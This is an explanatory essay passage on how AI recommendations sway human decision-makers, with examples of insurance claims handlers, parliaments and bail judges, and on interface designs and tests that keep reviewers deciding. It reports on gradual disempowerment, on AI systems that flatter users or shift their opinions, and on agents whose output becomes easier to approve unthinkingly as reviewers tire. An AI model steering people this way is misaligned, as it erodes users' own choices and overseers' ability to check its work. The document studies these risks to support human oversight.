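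The power to reverse a decision afterwards is weaker if reversal is expensive. Aghion and Tirole call it contingent delegation when an agent can act without approval but the principal can step in later at a high cost. The principal then corrects only the mistakes that cost her more than stepping in would. If an insurer's software pays claims overnight and recovering a payment costs £600 in staff time and legal fees, a £500 overpayment will stand even if someone notices it the next morning.

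In the most ambitious defence, the person may lose real authority, but this doesn't matter if the advice is good. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that handing decisions to an AI that shares their aims could increase their effective control. "Control" here means getting the result one wants, whoever chooses the means. In this sense, a passenger who asks a taxi driver to take her to the station controls where she ends up, even if the driver chooses the route.

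The passenger knew where she wanted to go before she got in, and she can see whether she has arrived. Many people who ask an AI for advice are not in that position. The board in the farm trial hadn't defined productivity, so the analyst and the agent had to settle part of the goal as well as the method. Advice can also change what people want, as when the writing assistant moved its users' opinions towards the position its suggestions favoured. Someone whose aims have shifted this way may be pleased with a result she would have rejected before taking the advice. The defence is therefore strongest when the person set the goal beforehand and can check independently whether it was met, as with a correct diagnosis.

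### The same advice for everyone

All of this concerns one decider and one adviser. If many people take advice from the same AI, a small influence on each can have a large effect on what they decide together.

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) made the best-known version of this argument, which they call *gradual disempowerment*. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises it as people gradually losing influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI systems become more capable than human experts, without any AI suddenly seizing control. A 2025 interview with David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, sets out the claim that this could happen even if every AI does exactly what people tell it. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* quotes a passage in which politicians still "ostensibly make the decisions" but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what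 the existing law is.

Such advice could matter even if politicians usually ignored it. Suppose the 101 members of a parliament all consult the same AI about a bill, then vote independently and remain free to ignore its advice. Each member has a 45% chance of voting yes if the AI advises against the bill and a 55% chance if it advises in favour. That difference is only 10 percentage points per member, but it raises the bill's chance of passing from about 16% to about 84%.

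The same thing can happen with sums of money. Suppose an insurer's handlers settle 10,000 claims a year, each time moving 40% of the way from their own valuation to the AI's. If the AI undervalues every claim by £500, each customer gets £200 less. If the handlers' own valuations are typically wrong by about £1,000, too high as often as too low, nobody will notice £200 in a single file. Across all the claims, though, the handlers' independent errors nearly cancel out, averaging only about £6 per claim, while the AI's error adds up to a £2 million loss for customers. The AI therefore accounts for almost all of the error in the total, even though the handlers gave their own judgement more weight in every case.

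These examples assume that people's own errors are independent. In a real parliament, members follow their parties, which can limit the AI's influence, or amplify it if party leaders take the same advice. The examples also describe shared influence on only one decision. Gradual disempowerment would require people to keep following such advice in many areas at once, and to fail to correct this as the results served them less and less.

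*thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that people with formal power or wealth could ask truthful AI systems whether they were about to lose control, and would have strong reasons to act on the answer. On this view, most citizens might lose influence to a small group of officials and owners, but all of humanity is unlikely to lose it unless the AI systems have aims of their own. The post estimates that scenarios in which everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI are about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It adds that a gradual problem leaves time to respond.

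This objection holds only if people can get truthful advice and want it. The same post also tries to make the best case for the other side, in which customers prefer AI systems that flatter them and companies find that truthful ones make their products look bad. Competition between firms and countries then puts anyone who slows down to check at a disadvantage. The post concludes that this story is coherent and more convincing than expected, but still unlikely on the scale needed.

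Jedlička has a different objection, that the scenario treats people as passive. He points out that new technology has often provoked organised resistance, from the Luddites who broke textile machinery in 1811–1812 to the screenwriters who demanded rules on AI in 2023. Such resistance could slow or reverse the spread of AI. But textile workers and screenwriters knew what they stood to lose, whereas a customer who receives £200 too little has no reason to protest unless someone compares thousands of claims and finds the underpayment. His objection is therefore more convincing for job losses than for a slow drift in decisions that people believe are their own.

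He also expects AI to develop differently in the United States, the European Union and China, because their laws and institutions differ. That would limit how many people take the same advice. But he thinks early choices about training data and rules within each region may have lasting effects on later models. If so, an error in the advice could outlast the version of the AI that introduced it.

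## Ways of presenting a recommendation that leave more of the choice to the person

A veto gives a claims handler little control if she can't recognise a bad proposal or easily put something else in its place. How well she can do either depends partly on what the AI hands her when it has finished its analysis. For the flooded kitchen, it could be any of these:

| Form | What the handler sees |
|---|---|
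| One recommendation | "Pay £4,200", with reasons |
| A preselected option | £4,200 already filled in, ready to submit |
| A prediction | "Repairs will cost about £4,200. Probability of fraud: 4 per cent" |
| The case for each option | Evidence for and against paying in full, paying in part and refusing |
| A question first | An empty box for her own figure, and the AI's figure once she has filled it in |

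Most of the experiments so far have shown that recommendations and preselected options strongly influence people. Researchers have tried other ways of presenting recommendations, hoping to weaken that influence without losing the benefit of good advice.

### Making people choose

If the insurer removes the preselected £4,200, the handler has to enter a figure herself. The best evidence on this kind of change comes from pensions. Until November 1997, a large American financial company required new employees to return a form within 30 days saying whether they wanted to join its savings plan. It then replaced the form with a telephone number they could ring at any time. *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) compared employees hired in the first seven months of 1997 with those hired in the same months of 1998.

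After three months, 69% of the employees who had to choose by a deadline were in the plan, compared with 41% of those who had to phone to enroll. The gap was 17 percentage points after two years and 5 points after three and a half. The deadline didn't seem to make people choose carelessly. On average, they immediately picked a savings rate close to the one that similar employees in the phone group took 30 months to reach.

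The company did not assign people to the two systems at random, and it changed other features of the plan at the same time. Most of those changes made the plan more attractive to the telephone group, so they probably made the effect of compulsory choice look smaller than it was. Carroll and colleagues also couldn't separate this effect from that of the switch from paper to telephone.

At the company Madrian and Shea studied, 86% of employees participated under automatic enrolment. Compulsory choice enrolled a smaller share of employees elsewhere. The two workforces differ, but the comparison suggests that a default keeps in some people who would say no if asked.

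Asking isn't always better. In Carroll and colleagues' economic model, compulsory choice works best when people want very different things and tend to put decisions off. A default works better when people know less than whoever sets it, and Carroll and colleagues recommend one for choosing investments. By the same reasoning, an empty box suits a handler who knows what kitchens cost, but not one who would have to guess.

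### Answering before seeing the AI

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) made cognitive forcing popular in research on AI advice. In its experiment, 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient three times out of four. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

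| Picked the right ingredient | No AI | AI shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right (implied by the other rows) | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, participants repeated its mistake 48% of the time with the forcing designs and 64% of the time when they saw its suggestion immediately. Even with forcing, they did much worse on those questions than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy was nearly the same with and without forcing, which implies that forcing made participants somewhat less accurate when the AI was right. Participants also found the forcing designs more complex. Those with more liking for or trust in the system did worse when it was wrong.

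The three forcing designs did not differ reliably from one another, so the experiment is weak evidence for answering first in particular. Later tests have been discouraging. Answering first did not help in the heart-sound trial, and it made almost no difference to radiologists who saw altered ratings of mammograms. In Anthropic's farm trial, analysts who had already stated a view often gave it up when the agent contradicted it.

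If the handler writes down £3,000 before she sees the AI's recommendation of £4,200, she may still raise her figure most of the way to it. But the insurer would have a record of how much she changed it, which an ordinary approval doesn't provide.

### Leaving out the recommendation

Withholding a recommendation prevents people from copying it when it is wrong. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested this with decisions about tutoring. When the AI's answer was wrong, professional tutors who saw it were wrong 66% of the time, and members of the public who saw it were wrong 76% of the time. People who saw no suggestion were wrong less often.

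The AI can give a prediction without a recommendation. Judges in Kentucky already had risk levels, and adding a recommendation changed up to 15 of every 100 bail decisions, so a prediction alone would presumably have left those decisions unchanged. But some predictions nearly determine the decision. A predicted repair cost of £4,200 is almost the same as a recommendation to pay £4,200 and can anchor the claims handler just as strongly.

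In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-driven decision support* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed an approach he calls evaluative AI. The system may rule out unlikely options, but the person chooses which of the rest to examine and asks for the evidence for and against each.

*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) tested part of this idea with 302 people, who judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The researchers chose the houses so that the AI misjudged half of them. One group saw the AI's answer and its evidence. Another saw evidence about that answer but not the answer itself, and a third saw the evidence for and against all three prices.

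| | Answer and evidence | Evidence, answer hidden | Evidence on every option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched the AI when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Departed from the AI when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Average time, in minutes | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

Showing people the evidence on every option reduced the first kind of error by 21 percentage points and increased the second by 7, and people took no longer. People who saw the evidence for an answer but not the answer itself often ignored the evidence, apparently because they couldn't tell what it supported.

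Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is right. If it is right with probability p, and the rates in the table stay the same, evidence on every option reduces the total when:

20.6 × (1 − p) > 6.6 × p

That holds only if p is below about 0.76. The true limit is probably lower, because some people who rejected a wrong price would have picked the other wrong one. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the single recommendation would have led to fewer errors. This is only a rough guide, because people might become less ready to follow an AI they saw fail half the time. Still, an experiment in which the AI is often wrong will tend to make withholding the answer look good.

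In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024), participants read 20 facts about each of four people and estimated the probability that the person earned more than the median. One group could click to see the evidence for and against, but the study found no significant improvement. Participants engaged only superficially with the evidence, even though accurate estimates earned a bonus of up to £6. *From Evidence to Decision* showed people the evidence without their having to ask, which may explain some of the difference. A busy claims handler might also skip evidence that takes a click to see.

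### The same accuracy with different mistakes

A recommendation can also change the kind of mistakes people make without changing their overall accuracy. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a theme was present. Some had no AI, some saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and others could explore the AI's evidence without a recommendation. Overall accuracy did not differ reliably between the groups, but people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say the theme was present.

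Benk and Miller measured this with signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell two things apart from how much evidence they demand:

threshold = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The hit rate is how often people report a theme that is present, and the false alarm rate is how often they report one that isn't. The function z converts each rate into standard deviations. Recommendations lowered the threshold by 0.19, and by 0.34 when they came with an explanation.

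Suppose a claims handler catches 50% of fraudulent claims and wrongly accuses 5% of honest customers. If her threshold for accusing someone falls by 0.19 and her skill stays the same, she will catch about 58% and wrongly accuse about 7%. If 20 of 1,000 claims are fraudulent, that means she catches one or two more frauds and accuses 22 more honest customers.

A lower threshold isn't always worse, since participants without AI were strict and may have missed many themes. The group that explored evidence without a recommendation kept a threshold close to that of participants without AI, but it differed from the recommendation group's by only 0.10, which could be due to chance. The difference in time was clearer, with people taking 48.5 seconds per decision when they explored the evidence and 28.9 seconds when they saw only a recommendation.

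### Something has to come first

Without the AI's £4,200, the first figure the handler sees may be the £5,500 the customer asked for. Removing one anchor can therefore give another more influence. Changing the order of the file doesn't avoid the problem, because something must still come first.

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, measured how much order matters by showing 278 people Amazon customer reviews and AI summaries for four products. The summaries were strongly positive or negative, whatever the reviews were like. On a five-point scale, a summary moved people's opinion of a product by about 0.89 points when it came before the reviews and 0.39 when it came after them. The reviews had about the same influence in either position. People also underestimated the AI's influence, ranking its summary as more helpful than the reviews in only 16% of cases, although it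 had moved them more in about 28%.

These figures measure the change right after people read each source, and real summaries are usually milder. Still, they are a reason to show the handler the photographs and the customer's account before the AI's summary of them. Someone would then have to decide which photographs to show first.

Any presentation also leaves something out, and the omission can steer people even when the screen appears balanced. In *From Evidence to Decision*, all the evidence for one house favoured a medium price, and everyone who explained their choice after seeing the evidence on every option picked medium, although the correct answer was high. An AI that lists three reasons to pay the customer and one weak reason to refuse has practically recommended paying.

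An AI's silence can influence people too. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), some participants read that the AI would offer advice when it was likely to help, then received advice on only six of eight tasks. A handler with such a system could reasonably take silence to mean that her figure was fine. The paper also notes that staying silent sometimes withheld accurate advice.

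Even experiments designed to avoid a default can contain one. Kornowicz's participants, including those without AI, gave their estimates on a slider that started at 50%. The form that forced new employees to choose also had an unpublicised fallback, because the company left anyone who didn't return it out of the plan. Only 5% failed to return it, so the fallback mattered little there, but it would matter more for a tired handler who leaves the box empty.

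### Designing agents for the people who oversee them

Better interfaces may not be enough if the work wears people down. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising an agent for long periods erodes the attention and skill it requires. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which tired reviewers approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, developers train the agent on those approvals, and its later work becomes even easier to approve without thought.

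They want developers to treat reviewers' needs as seriously as the agent's capability. Under their proposals, the claims handler would enter her own figure before seeing the AI's, and would choose between alternatives when a lot is at stake. She would also work out the figure for some claims without AI to keep up her skills, take regular breaks and have no target for the number of claims she closes. Her employer would plant known errors to check whether she catches them.

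This position paper reports no experiment of its own, and the evidence for its proposals is uneven. Researchers have tested having people answer first and showing advice on demand, with the mixed results described above. Mitchell and colleagues also cite earlier research on rotating tasks and on breaks. Their two new proposals are to track whether reviewers stop asking for more information when the stakes rise, and to check whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewer tires. They recommend combining several measures but report no test of a combination.

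Their central claim, that overseeing AI makes people worse at overseeing it, also needs more direct evidence. Some of the research they cite concerns students and people writing essays with chatbots, whose work differs from a reviewer's. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes most of the wider research on oversight as conceptual or based on controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. A trial that followed reviewers for months, with and without these measures, would be much more informative than another hour-long experiment.

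### Testing whether reviewers still decide

An insurer can measure how much its AI influences its own handlers without waiting for such a trial. It can hide the recommendation from handlers on a random sample of claims while the software still records it, as the researchers in Dane County did with bail. Suppose handlers agree with the AI on 180 of 200 claims when they see its recommendation and on 150 of 200 when they don't. Seeing it raises agreement by 15 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 8 to 22. That is 60% of the cases in which they would otherwise have disagreed. With only 50 claims in each group, the interval would be about 0 to 30, which is too wide to be very useful.

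If each claim takes ten minutes longer without the recommendation, hiding it on 200 claims adds about 33 hours of work. If handlers working alone also get five more claims in every 100 wrong, ten more customers will receive a wrong decision. The insurer can avoid much of that harm by revealing the recommendation after the handler has entered her decision but before it takes effect. The insurer can still use her first decision for the measurement, though she may take less care over it if she knows she will see the AI's answer.

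Another method varies the recommendation itself. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), participants chose a pension portfolio from eleven products, then saw one of two AI recommendations and could revise their choice. Two OpenAI models had produced the recommendations from identical information, and one model favoured riskier products, so the researchers could vary the advice without inventing a bad recommendation.

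An insurer could do the same if its policies allow two ways of valuing a kitchen. Say the two valuations of each claim are £400 apart, and a coin flip decides which one the handler sees. If payments average £240 more after the higher valuation, the anchoring index is 240 ÷ 400 = 0.6. It would be unfair to let customers lose money on a coin flip, so the insurer could top up the lower payments. With 100 claims in the lower group, that would cost about £24,000. Using closed claims would be much cheaper, but handlers might behave differently if they knew no customer was waiting.

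Neither test shows whether handlers are right to follow the advice. Planted errors can help show this, but only if other handlers see the same claims without the AI's answer, so that it's clear how many of the errors people would make anyway. Someone also has to remove the planted claims before the software pays them.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people may change how they work to improve their numbers. A handler whose manager counts overrides can reject a few good recommendations each week to look independent. Reporting results only for whole teams would reduce that temptation, as would asking handlers to explain a random sample of approvals as well as every override. The insurer would also have to repeat the tests when it changes the model or the screen, because handlers who caught the old system's mistakes may miss the new one's.
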